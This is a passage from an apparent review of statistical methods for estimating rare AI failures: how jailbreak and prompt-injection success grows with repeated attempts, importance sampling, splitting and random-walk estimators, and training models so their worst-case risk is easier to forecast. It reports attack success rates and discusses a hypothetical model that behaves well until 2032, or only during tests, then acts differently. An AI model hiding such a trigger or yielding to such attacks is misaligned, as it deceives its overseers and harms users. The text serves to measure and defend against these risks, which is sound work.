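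*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) had earlier used a similar Beta fit and provides a stronger comparison. It compared this fit with a power law fitted by linear regression and with a cruder Beta fit. The paper's method was the most accurate on mathematics problems, programming problems and harmful requests.

Nine of Feng and colleagues' 12 forecasts were too low, which is dangerous because it understates the risk. The largest error was about six points, with a forecast of 82.5% and a true value of 88.6%. They also checked whether the Beta distribution fitted the data, and it passed in nine of the 12 combinations. The average forecast error was 1.2 points in those nine and 2.9 points in the other three, so a poor fit is a useful warning of larger errors.

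The choice of judge mattered more than the forecast error. One attack on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded within 1,000 attempts for 97.6% of requests according to one judge and 88.0% according to the other. Repeated attempts also give a judge more chances to raise a false alarm.

A developer can also turn the formula around to estimate how many attempts an attacker would need to reach a target share:

N = n × [(1 − share after n)/(1 − target)]^(1/α)

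If an attacker's success rate is 50% after 100 attempts per request, reaching 95% would take about 32,000 attempts per request if α is 0.4, but only about 1,800 if α is 0.8. The formula from Feng and colleagues therefore implies that risk grows more slowly when α is small, although they describe a small α as a sign that risk grows quickly.

This estimate is much less certain than a forecast for a fixed number of attempts. Even if a tester knew the exact success probability of each of 159 requests, an estimated α of 0.4 would have a standard error of about 0.036. With the starting share held at 50%, the 95% interval for α gives a forecast of 77% to 83% for 1,000 attempts, but a range of about 13,000 to 110,000 for the number of attempts needed to reach 95%. Feng and colleagues tested such estimates in three cases, starting from 200 attempts, and their estimates were off by 4% to 19%. These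 were short extrapolations, since the true answers were between 223 and 484 attempts.

### Why rankings can reverse

An attack that does better on a single attempt can do worse over many. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. Their fitted distributions imply average success rates on a single attempt of about 27% for attack A and 15% for attack B. By 15 attempts, B was ahead, and within 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for A. The fitted α was 0.16 for A and 0.37 for B. Attack A worked easily on some requests but had almost no chance on many others, so more attempts helped it less.

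Rankings of models can reverse for the same reason. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of giving in on each attempt at any request, while another always gives in to a tenth of the requests and never to the rest. On one attempt, the first model looks ten times safer (1% against 10%). Within 100 attempts, an attacker would succeed on 63% of requests to the first model but only 10% of requests to the second. Similarly, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt at a problem while reducing the share of problems it solves within 256 attempts.

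Some developers now report how often attacks succeed within different numbers of attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes such figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15, a tenfold increase. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate rose about 6.5-fold, from 3.1% to 20.0%. If every target had an independent 3.1% chance of failing on each attempt, at least one of 15 attempts on Sol would have succeeded 38% of the time. The reported rate was lower, which suggests that some targets were much harder to attack than others.

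How fast risk grows with repeated attempts also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th, or 57.1% by the 200th with additional safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, it never succeeded in 200 attempts. An α fitted in one setting may therefore be little use for predicting risk in another.

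### The dispute over the power law

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, challenges the Beta law, arguing that success probabilities are closer to log-normal and that there is no clean power law. The paper reports that log-normal forecasts of the share of requests with no success after 10,000 attempts were off by a factor of about 1.2 for two models, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta law.

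Under a log-normal distribution, extremely hard requests are rarer than under any power law, so the effective exponent slowly rises with the number of attempts. The two laws can give similar results over the range of a typical test. For example, both could give success on 50% of requests within 100 attempts and 80% within 1,000. After 10,000 attempts, the share with no success would then be 7.9% under the Beta law and about 4.5% under the log-normal. After 100,000 attempts, it would be 3.2% under the Beta law and about 0.5% under the log-normal. If the log-normal is right, a developer who relies on the Beta law will overestimate the share of requests that still have no success after many attempts. The laws again differ in tail shape, because the number of attempts needed has a positive ξ under the Beta law and a ξ of zero under the log-normal.

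Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Depth, Not Breadth*. They found that a single Beta distribution fits poorly when attacks almost always succeed on some requests and almost never on others.

Published figures for an older model show how large the resulting error could be. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. A Beta distribution that matches the first two figures would forecast about 85% for 100 attempts. Dividing the targets into two groups gives a much better fit. If each attempt had a 7.5% chance of success against 63% of targets and no chance against the rest, the three figures would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%. Three figures are too few to establish that this explanation is right, and the attempts may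 not have been independent. But if it is right, an attacker would gain almost nothing by making 1,000 attempts instead of 100, whereas under the Beta distribution the success rate would keep rising.

Feng and colleagues allow for this possibility by adding a share of requests that never succeed, so the curve levels off below 100%. That share is hard to estimate because, after 100 failed attempts, a request that can never succeed looks the same as one that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts.

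Testing more requests doesn't solve this problem. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that n attempts at each request reveal only the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n, even with unlimited requests. In general, these averages don't determine the success rate beyond n attempts. If a tester knows only that a share q of requests had no success after n attempts, the share with no success after N attempts can be anywhere from q^(N/n) to q. For q = 50%, n = 100 and N = 1,000, the range is 0.1% to 50%, matching the top and bottom rows of the earlier table.

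Counting the successes on each request can narrow the range, especially with more attempts per request. Singh and Singh calculated this for 128 mathematics problems attempted by Llama-3-70B, assuming the tester knew the distribution of success counts exactly. With 16 attempts per problem, the share still unsolved after 1,000 attempts could be from 0.003% to 7.6%. With 64 attempts per problem, it had to be between 3.1% and 3.2%.

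They also found that the Beta forecast failed badly on a set of 127 easier problems. It predicted that 0.001% would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, but the true figure was about 0.2%. Almost all of that share came from one problem, which the model solved in only 13 of 10,000 attempts. It solved every other problem more than 20% of the time. The error was small in percentage points, but the forecast failed to account for the only problem with a real chance of remaining unsolved.

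These calculations all assume that each request's success probability stays fixed across attempts. Kazdan and colleagues exclude attackers who use the results of earlier attempts to improve later ones. An attacker who learns from refusals can raise the probability with each attempt, and may then succeed on more requests than the upper end of Singh and Singh's range.

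## What can be done when failures are too rare to sample directly?

A tester who samples directly needs about 100 failures to estimate their probability to within about 10%. If one response in a million is harmful, that takes about 100 million responses. Statisticians and physicists reduce the number of samples needed with several methods that make the rare event common in a simulation and then correct the estimate for the change.

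### Importance sampling

Let p(x) be the probability that the model under test, the target, gives response x, and let h(x) be 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise. Let q(x) be the probability of the same response under a substitute model that gives harmful responses more often. Then

P(harmful) = Σ p(x) × h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

The last sum is an average over responses drawn from the substitute, so the tester can sample from the substitute and count each harmful response as p(x)/q(x) of a failure instead of one. This ratio is the response's weight. For a language model, the tester can calculate p(x) and q(x) from the probabilities of the successive word fragments.

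Suppose the target has two possible harmful answers to a request, with probabilities of 2 and 8 in a million, so the true total is 10 in a million. The table shows how often two substitutes give each answer.

| Harmful answer | Target | Good substitute | Weight | Poor substitute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 in a million | 10% | 0.00002 | 30% | 0.0000067 |
| Second | 8 in a million | 20% | 0.00004 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.8 |

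A thousand samples from the good substitute will contain about 100 copies of the first answer and 200 of the second. The estimate is then

(100 × 0.00002 + 200 × 0.00004) / 1,000 = 0.00001

or 10 in a million, with a standard error of about 5%. Direct sampling would need about 38 million responses for the same precision.

The method is unbiased, meaning the average estimate over many repeated tests equals the true probability. The good substitute gives the first answer 50,000 times as often as the target does, but each occurrence counts as only 1/50,000 of a failure, so the two cancel. The method is unbiased with any substitute that can produce every harmful response the target can.

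An unbiased estimate can still be wrong nearly every time. The poor substitute gives the second answer so rarely that 1,000 samples have a 99% chance of missing it. If they miss it, the estimate will be about 2 in a million, which is five times too low, and its apparent standard error will be only 5%. In most of the remaining tests, the second answer will appear once and make the estimate about 80 times too high. These errors balance out on average over many tests, but that doesn't help a tester who runs only one.

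The ideal substitute would give only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the target does. Every weight would then equal the true probability, and one sample would be enough, but the tester would have to know that probability already to build such a substitute. Hilton (2025) explains in the talk *Low probability estimation* that a practical substitute has to make failures common, but that if it concentrates on a small subset of them, the remaining failures get enormous weights.

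### A less cautious copy of the model

Angell and colleagues needed 10,000 responses per request, more than three million in total, to find that 74% of harmful requests drew at least one harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B. To get similar information with less computation, they used importance sampling with a modified copy of the model that refused less often.

A stronger modification produces more harmful answers but also more extreme weights. They therefore blended the copy with the original model and used a tenth of the requests to find the settings that gave the most precise estimates. With 1,000 weighted samples per request, most estimates were close to those from 10,000 direct samples. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and that 500 are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

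They also estimated how often two models would make up facts or flatter the user when asked leading but harmless questions, 20 for each fault. Importance sampling had a larger advantage for flattery, the rarer fault.

These comparisons can't confirm the method's accuracy for much rarer failures. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which direct sampling had found no harmful answer, and 10,000 direct samples will miss a one-in-100,000 failure about 90% of the time. Even for a one-in-10,000 failure, the direct estimate is usually based on one or two harmful answers. The saving could be greater for rarer failures, but only if the modified copy still produces all the important kinds of failure.

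Angell and colleagues then used the method to study the effect of wording. They had Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, none of them meant to bypass safety training. The paraphrases often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

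The figure of 5 in a trillion is far too low to check by direct sampling, and the highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high. But fresh samples confirmed that wording affects how often the model gives harmful answers. The table shows the share of 100 requests that drew at least one harmful answer in 100 direct samples, for the original wording and the paraphrase with the highest estimate.

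| Model | Original wording | Riskiest paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

Some paraphrases also changed the request slightly. In one original request, a customer wants to dispute a credit-card charge to "trick" a shop into giving a refund. The paraphrase leaves out the trickery and asks for help to proceed legally, so a model has less reason to refuse. Even so, a developer who measures one wording precisely may learn little about the same request in other words.

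The developer therefore needs a forecast for queries outside the test, which importance sampling doesn't provide. Angell and colleagues forecast the risk for unseen queries by counting the evaluation queries above a threshold, so their forecast is zero at any threshold that no evaluation query exceeds. In an appendix, they say that they don't rely on the limiting distributions of extreme value theory, but suggest that their estimates could improve the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, which mostly used fixed sentences.

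### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Multilevel splitting breaks one very rare event into a series of moderately rare ones. The tester draws 1,000 random inputs, keeps the 100 with the highest risk scores, and makes small random changes to copies of them until there are again 1,000 inputs, all scoring above the lowest of the 100. Repeating this raises the level each time. If the failures lie nine levels up and a tenth of the inputs pass each level, the estimated failure probability is

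(1/10)^9 = 1 in a billion

Under ideal conditions, nine rounds of 1,000 inputs would estimate this probability with a standard error of about 28%. Direct sampling would need about 12 billion inputs for the same precision. In practice, splitting takes more computation than in the ideal case, because the tester has to change each copy many times before it becomes nearly independent of the original.

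According to Wu and Hilton, Webb and colleagues applied this method to image classifiers in 2019. It estimates how common misclassified images are, whereas CLEVER estimates the distance to the nearest one. The Alignment Research Center, the non-profit research group where Wu and Hilton did their work, says in a summary of it that splitting could be adapted to language models but would still have to find examples of the failure. Splitting also depends on a score that rises as inputs get closer to causing the failure. If one exact string triggers a fault and similar strings have ordinary scores, the score can't guide the search to that string.

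*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to responses while the model is still writing them. Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished responses look dangerous and together represent 1% of the probability. The tester replaces them with 500 copies that share this 1%, thins the other 990 responses to 500 that share the remaining 99%, and lets the model continue all 1,000. After several such rounds, the estimate is the total probability assigned to the harmful responses. It is unbiased however the tester groups the responses, because every continuation comes from the original model.

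Liu and colleagues compared this method with Angell and colleagues' on a small model trained to write children's stories. For one story opening, about 1.24 in 100,000 continuations were toxic. Each method had 14,336 samples per test, and they repeated each test 40 times.

| Method | Average estimate, per 100,000 | Standard deviation between tests |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting, grouped first by the model's internal activity and later by toxicity | 1.29 | 2.00 |
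| Splitting, grouped by toxicity alone | 1.86 | 4.79 |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 1.67 | 3.72 |
| Direct sampling (calculated) | 1.24 | 2.94 |

Only the first version was more precise than direct sampling, and the gain was only about what doubling the number of direct samples would give. An unfinished story may contain nothing toxic yet, so its toxicity is a poor predictor of how toxic the finished story will be. The average estimates differ too little, relative to the variation between tests, to show that any of these methods is biased. The figure used as the true value is also uncertain, since it comes from about 13 toxic stories among roughly a million.

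Angell and colleagues' method did worse than direct sampling here, despite its 10-to-20-fold saving in their own tests. Liu and colleagues were testing a competitor's method on a different kind of model and task. The size of any saving depends on how well the substitute suits the task. In a second comparison, on three categories of harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the better version of splitting was off by 14% to 26%, and Angell and colleagues' method by 31% to 129%. Each figure comes from five tests.

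Liu and colleagues also show what happens if a developer later broadens its definition of harm. For a different story opening, they lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the old samples. The lower threshold made failures more than six times as common. Most of the splitting estimates stayed within 3% of the reference value. The estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was 58% too low, because its substitute had concentrated on the most toxic stories and produced too few of the milder ones. The poor substitute in the worked example had the same problem.

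### A random walk through possible responses

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a Markov chain, here a random walk through complete responses in which each step depends only on the current response. At each step, the response is cut at a random point and the model writes a new ending. The procedure always accepts an ending that raises the score and sometimes accepts one that lowers it. Over time, the walk visits high-scoring responses far more often than the model would produce them. The researchers repeat the walk several times, varying how strongly it favors high scores, and then reweight all the responses to recover their probabilities under the model.

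The researchers tested the random walk on another small story-writing model, estimating how often the model would write something very hard to read, as scored by a readability formula. The random walk and direct sampling each used about 400 million word fragments. The walk could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower, but some of its estimates for the rarest outputs changed by nearly 100% when the researchers doubled the number of steps. They think those estimates are probably right to within an order of magnitude.

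Unlike tail extrapolation, the method also produced examples of the failures. Many of the least readable stories repeated a syllable dozens of times, as in "Trurururu", yet the model gave this text a high probability. Developers can use such examples to look for a simple filter, such as a limit on repetition.

The basic version needs only the model's responses, so outside researchers could use it without the model's weights. But the score must change gradually. If a judge gives every refusal a zero, the walk has no direction to follow, and Dorman and colleagues say the tester must then construct a smoother substitute score.

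This takes a lot of computation because each walk covers only one prompt. Dorman and colleagues put the total at about a billion word fragments for their single prompt. Google has reported processing about 10^15 a month across all its systems. At that rate, one prompt would take those systems less than three seconds, and ten thousand prompts would take about seven hours.

### Searching for rare inputs

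The methods for language models described so far start from a given prompt and estimate how often the response is harmful. Wu and Hilton instead studied models that always give their most probable output, so the rare event depends on the input. They tested three small language models, with one, two and four layers, on random sequences of 21 to 34 word fragments from eight sources, including English words, Spanish text and Python code. They counted it as a "failure" when the model chose one particular word fragment as its next output, which is harmless.

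The researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each source to find the true probabilities. They then selected up to 256 target fragments with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 model runs, so direct sampling would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

Two of the methods used importance sampling. One treated each position in the input independently and made fragments more common if they tended to raise the target's score. The other used a random walk over whole inputs, which can find fragments that matter only in combination. Both used gradients to choose which fragments to favour.

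The other two methods extrapolated from the model's internal activity without searching for an input that produced the target. The simpler one measured how far the target's score fell below the highest score on each input, fitted a normal curve to these gaps, and used the curve to estimate the probability that the target would score highest.

The more elaborate method splits the model's final internal state on each input into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. About 65,000 recorded states give 4.3 billion combinations, and the estimated probability is the share of these combinations that would make the model choose the target. If both parts contribute equally and are independent, the method needs about 32,000 samples to detect a one-in-a-billion event.

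The table converts Wu and Hilton's average squared errors into typical error factors. A value of 5 means estimates were typically too high or too low by a factor of five.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every target | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Normal curve fitted to the gaps | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Recombined internal states | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, independent positions | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
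| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

The paper's main measure of error gives the same ranking. Importance sampling was the most accurate, and the random walk did better on the largest model, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of words. Recombination improved with more samples but levelled off at a worse accuracy than importance sampling, which suggests that the two parts weren't independent. Recombination saved some computation because it could reuse the same samples for every target, while importance sampling had to start again for each one.

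All these errors would probably be larger in practice, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them. The adjustment used a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other targets, and a tester would not normally know those probabilities. For the rarest targets, the true probabilities were themselves estimated from only about four occurrences.

We can't judge extreme value theory by the normal curve's poor result, because that curve was fitted to all the gaps, most of them from ordinary inputs. Hilton reports that the middle of such distributions predicts their tails poorly. Wu and Hilton did not try fitting a tail to the smallest gaps alone.

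### Estimating a failure without finding one

Importance sampling gives an estimate of zero if the tester never finds a failure. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a string of 256 binary digits that look random. Nobody has a practical way to find an input whose hash begins with 100 zeros, but the probability of such a hash is easy to estimate. Treating the digits as coin flips gives 2^(−100), or about one in 10^30.

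Hilton gives an example closer to the concerns of AI safety, in which a model checks the date on every input, behaves well until 2032 and then does something completely different. A tester could put false dates on news articles, but a capable model might notice other details that didn't fit, such as the wrong president. In principle, someone who could read the model's internal workings would find the branch that depends on the date without forging a convincing article from 2032.

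The tester would still need a set of inputs that includes convincing ones, but wouldn't have to know which ones were convincing. Hilton suggests randomizing the details that are hard to guess, such as the president's name. Suppose the model makes three independent checks, and each passes on one randomized article in 1,000. All three will pass on about one in a billion. Testing a million articles would almost certainly turn up none that pass all three. But a method that could identify the three checks inside the model could estimate the rate by multiplying their probabilities.

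The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of a catastrophic output by tracking the whole distribution of inputs through the network, using an approximate description of the activations at each layer. Even a rough estimate could distinguish a harmless model from one that deliberately behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere, because the second should have a much higher probability of catastrophe.

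The same essay gives reasons why this approach fails. An approximate description of one layer can lose the connection between two results of the same calculation. Suppose a network computes a complicated yes-or-no property of its input, computes it again in the next layer, and outputs 1 if the two answers agree. The answers always agree, so the output is always 1, but a description that treats them as independent coin flips gives a probability of 50%. The Alignment Research Center also acknowledges that exact answers are infeasible to compute in general. And if a failure is triggered only by one specific input that the testers can't include even in a randomized set, the estimate will miss it.

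According to the essay, methods of this kind had not yet beaten importance sampling, and Wu and Hilton found the same. The Center has since turned to simpler networks. Hilton describes its guiding conjecture, the "matching sampling principle," which holds that a method that reasons from the network's structure should be able to estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well. The method may first need a hint about where to look, for example if someone has hidden a trigger in the network.

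*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method for estimating the average output of wide multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are among the simplest neural networks, when their weights are random. The method uses no sampling and is substantially more efficient than direct sampling. But these networks have not been trained, so they lack the learned structure that such a method would have to find in a trained one. Hilton expects trained networks to be much harder. The argument for reading a model's internals is sound in principle, but nobody has yet shown that it works for dangerous behaviour in a large trained model.

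### How the methods compare with extrapolation

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Main assumption | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme value extrapolation | A risk score for each input | Scoring the evaluation set | The tail keeps its shape beyond the data | Kinds of input absent from the test |
| Importance sampling | Probabilities under the original and substitute distributions | Building the substitute, then sampling for each query or target | The substitute covers every important kind of failure | Kinds the substitute rarely produces |
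| Multilevel splitting | A score for near-failures or unfinished responses | Many rounds of sampling | The score rises on the way to a failure | Sudden failures with no warning in the score |
| Markov chain sampling | Responses and a gradual score | Hundreds of millions of word fragments per prompt in the published test | The walk runs long enough to reach every kind of failure | Kinds separated from the rest by low scores |
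| Reading internals | The model's weights and internal activity | Unknown for large trained models | The method recognizes the structure that causes failures | Structure it overlooks or misreads |

Extrapolation and the methods that read a model's internals can give an estimate above zero even when the tester has found no failures. The three sampling methods have to produce failures, which makes their estimates easier to check and gives the developer examples to fix. But producing failures also means deliberately generating harmful material, which is one reason Schwarzer and Niekum prefer extrapolation.

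A developer can combine these methods. Importance sampling can measure the elicitation probability of each query in an evaluation set, and the Gumbel-tail method can then extrapolate from the highest of those values to a larger deployment. With 500 responses per query, as many as Jones and colleagues drew in their hardest cases, importance sampling could measure probabilities of around one in 10,000, which 500 direct samples would usually miss. Angell and colleagues and Dorman and colleagues both propose such combinations, but neither group has tested one. Sampling error could distort the top ten scores, since a query can reach the top ten because its estimated probability happens to be too high.

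Importance sampling could also help with kinds of queries that are too rare to appear in an ordinary test. In Schwarzer and Niekum's password game, 0.32% of queries ended in a specially optimized string, and a test of 44 queries usually contained none. A tester could add these strings to half of the test queries, or 22, and give each of those queries a weight of 0.0032/0.5, or 0.0064. But the tester would have to know that the strings exist and how often users send them.

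## Can training make the worst failures smaller or easier to forecast?

The methods described so far estimate the risk of a finished model. A developer can also use a fitted tail during training, either to make the model's worst outcomes less severe or to make them easier to forecast from a small test.

### Limiting extreme costs

In reinforcement learning, an agent uses trial and error to learn a policy, a rule for choosing actions that bring high rewards and low costs. Training usually aims for a good average result, which a policy can achieve despite occasional disasters. A developer can instead minimize the conditional value at risk, the average cost in a chosen worst fraction of episodes. But if that fraction is 0.2% and each training step simulates 2,000 episodes, the average comes from only four of them.

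Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, estimated this average from a generalized Pareto fit. At each step, their algorithm chooses a threshold u between the 79th and 98th percentiles of the costs and fits ξ and σ to the costs above it. The estimated average of the worst fraction is then

u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ]

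where s is the share of costs above u divided by the chosen worst fraction. At ξ = 0, the formula becomes u + σ(1 + ln s). If 200 of 2,000 costs exceed u, then s is 0.1/0.002 = 50, and the estimate is u + 4.9σ for ξ = 0 but u + 17.4σ for ξ = 0.4. The fit uses 200 costs instead of four, but the result still depends heavily on ξ. The algorithm therefore rejects any ξ above 0.9, and it returns to the plain average if no threshold passes a goodness-of-fit test.

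When the simulated costs followed a generalized Pareto distribution exactly, this algorithm approached the best policy faster than one that used the plain average. The advantage was largest for the heaviest tail. In a more realistic test, a bank that had sold an option had to decide how much of one kind of risk to offset by buying other options. The Pareto version again came closer to the best policy, especially with 1,000 simulations per step, where the worst 0.1% is a single simulation. Neither version settled on the exact optimum.

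The policies in these tests had only one adjustable parameter. The algorithm needs an extra batch of simulations for each parameter, which is impractical for a neural network. In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) avoided these extra simulations by holding the threshold fixed at each step and differentiating the formula with respect to all the parameters at once. They trained networks to hedge an option that rarely pays out but can be very costly after a sudden jump in the share price.

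On 100,000 ordinary price paths, the network trained with the Pareto fit and the one trained with the plain average performed almost identically, with largest losses of 48.8 and 50.1. On 3,000 paths chosen from the most extreme 0.1% of option payoffs, the average loss was 10.0 with the Pareto fit and 17.5 without it. Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution that this does not imply an equal reduction in overall risk. In their training runs, both methods were meant to minimize the average of the worst 0.1% of the policy's own losses, and they ended with similar values. The Pareto fit therefore appears to reduce losses in extreme market movements, but it did not clearly reduce the policy's worst losses overall.

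Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used a Pareto fit to limit costs while maximizing reward. Standard methods keep the average cost below a limit, but many individual episodes may still exceed it. Their algorithm, EVO, adds a margin:

average cost + margin ≤ limit

The margin is a quantile of a generalized Pareto distribution fitted to the amounts by which costs exceed their average. Suppose half of all episodes cost more than the average, and their excess costs follow an exponential distribution with scale σ = 5. For only one episode in ten to exceed the limit, the margin must be 5 × ln 5, or about 8. If the limit is 25, the average cost must stay below about 17. EVO also replays the most extreme experiences more often.

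Gao and colleagues tested EVO in eight simulated environments where robots had to avoid hazards, stay within boundaries or obey a speed limit. EVO quickly brought the average cost below the limit of 25 and kept it there, while earning similar rewards to a standard method that limits only the average cost. EVO ranked first of five methods in seven of the eight environments on a score that combines reward with the frequency of violations, although several leads were small.

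These results support adding a margin, but they are weak evidence that the fitted tail is accurate. The fit uses the average cost as its threshold, which is far below the region where the limit theorems apply, and the main experiments used only 20 samples per fit. EVO also shrinks the margin whenever the average cost is below the cost limit, so the margin doesn't correspond to a fixed probability of violation. The paper's theoretical guarantee of "zero violation" concerns the average cost, not every episode.

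EVO's reuse of data from earlier policies may distort the tail further. The paper's formula multiplies each old cost by the ratio of the current policy's probability of taking the same action to the earlier policy's. Importance sampling would instead weight the sample by that ratio and leave the cost unchanged. Multiplying the cost can give the right average, but it can also turn a cost of 10 into a cost of 20 that no episode produced.

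### Training on the forecast error

Lowering a model's risk doesn't necessarily make the remaining risk easier to forecast. If training lowers every risk score by the same factor, the tail keeps its shape, so the forecast may still be too low. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tuned models to make the Gumbel-tail forecast more accurate. The idea builds on *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025), in which Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum trained agents to perform well and to make their performance easier to evaluate.

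No forecasting formula can account for a kind of query missing from the test. But if training makes the model respond to rare queries much as it responds to common ones, a test of common queries also provides evidence about the rare ones.

In the password game, where a model must keep a secret password, Schwarzer and Niekum trained on 33 passwords and tested on seven others. For each training password, the procedure was:

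1. Split its 935 prompts at random into an evaluation set of 44 and a deployment set of 891.
2. Fit the forecast line to the ten highest evaluation scores and extend it.
3. Compare the line with the highest deployment scores and add up the weighted squared errors.
4. Adjust the model to reduce this total, with a penalty for moving away from the original model.
5. Make a new random split and repeat, for 200 steps in all.

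Step 3 uses several deployment scores because the j-th highest of 891 scores is roughly the highest to expect among 891/j prompts. One deployment set can therefore test forecasts for many deployment sizes. The weights make each tenfold increase in size count equally.

The new splits in step 5 stop the model from learning to give higher scores to the particular prompts in the evaluation set, as it did when the researchers kept the same split throughout. Those higher scores raised the forecast to match the deployment scores, but the improvement did not carry over to new passwords.

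### Preventing the model from becoming riskier

A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. If the forecast is too low, raising the evaluation scores will raise the line. If the forecast is too high, raising the deployment scores will close the gap from the other side. In a test without a safeguard, the squared forecast error for new passwords fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. (The errors are in orders of magnitude, so a squared error of 1 means a factor of 10.)

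Schwarzer and Niekum's main safeguard, the improving-only mask, blocks every training signal that would raise a risk score. When the forecast is too low, training can still lower the most dangerous deployment scores towards the forecast, but no signal can push the evaluation scores up to close the gap. Lowering one score may still raise another, because all the scores depend on the same model parameters, so the researchers still had to measure the risk after training.

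The test without the mask used an early version of the procedure, with fixed splits and only 50 steps. Adding the mask to that version cut the highest leak probability to about 3 in a trillion, but the squared forecast error rose from 2.9 to 6.36. The full procedure improved both. The comparison shows why training needs a safeguard, but it doesn't show how much the mask alone affects forecast accuracy.

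### Results in the two main tests

The second main test used a gridworld, a simulated 8-by-8 grid in which an agent must reach a goal within ten moves. About 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps and the rest had none. An evaluation set of 96 layouts therefore usually had no traps, while a deployment set of 1,920 had about three layouts with them.

The researchers compared forecastability training with direct training, which lowered the risk scores in the password game and maximized the agent's return in the gridworld. They also tried calibration, which leaves the model unchanged and corrects the forecasts using past errors. The table shows how many times smaller the squared forecast error became on new passwords and layouts.

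| Method | Password game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration alone | under 6 | 6 |
| Direct training | under 6 | 15 |
| Direct training and calibration | under 6 | 26 |
| Forecastability training | about 60 | 14 |
| Forecastability training and calibration | about 75 | 52 |

In the password game, the typical forecast error fell from a factor of about 60 to a factor of less than 2. But both forecastability training and direct training also lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. No realistic deployment would produce a leak at such low probabilities, so the precision of the forecast hardly matters.

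Forecastability training also damaged the model less than direct training did. After forecastability training, the models answered 14 to 16 of 16 ordinary prompts normally, depending on the run. After direct training, they answered zero to nine normally, and most often stopped after their reasoning without replying.

In the gridworld, forecastability training improved the uncorrected forecast no more than direct training did. But it raised the agent's average return by 27%, compared with 18% for direct training, and it gained much more from calibration.

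In these gridworld experiments, the researchers calculated the agent's regret exactly, which is rarely possible outside a simple simulation. In another experiment, they estimated each layout's score from sample episodes during training. With eight episodes per layout, forecastability training reduced the squared error about 22-fold, compared with 8-fold for direct training. With one episode per layout, the forecast still improved, but average return fell from about 0.76 to 0.16.

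The method also worked when the evaluation prompts came only from the mildest family and the deployment prompts came from the others. The typical error fell from a factor of about 5,000 to about 5. But the training sets had the same mismatch, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can handle an unexpected shift.

The first run on a larger model, with 8 billion parameters, reduced the squared error only 1.44-fold, partly because the forecasts were already fairly accurate. The original model leaked the password almost every time on many prompts, and evaluation sets often contained such prompts. Training was also too short. Longer or faster training on the same prompts reduced the error 6-fold to 34-fold.

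The researchers then gave the models stricter instructions, to make leaks rare again, and generated new attacks. The average reduction was at least 131-fold at all four model sizes, from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. Results still varied widely between runs. The three runs at 8 billion parameters gave reductions of 6-fold, 162-fold and 224-fold.

### Changing the model as little as possible

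A developer may want a better forecast without altering a model that has already passed other tests. The main procedure is unsuitable for this because it can improve the forecast by lowering all the scores and narrowing their spread. If the spread of the logarithms of the leak probabilities halves, the forecast errors roughly halve too, even if the tail is no straighter.

Schwarzer and Niekum's minimal-change version uses two different constraints. The first penalizes any score that rises above its original value, though a score that has fallen during training may rise back to that value. The second penalty keeps the spread of the highest scores close to what it would be if the original tail were straight.

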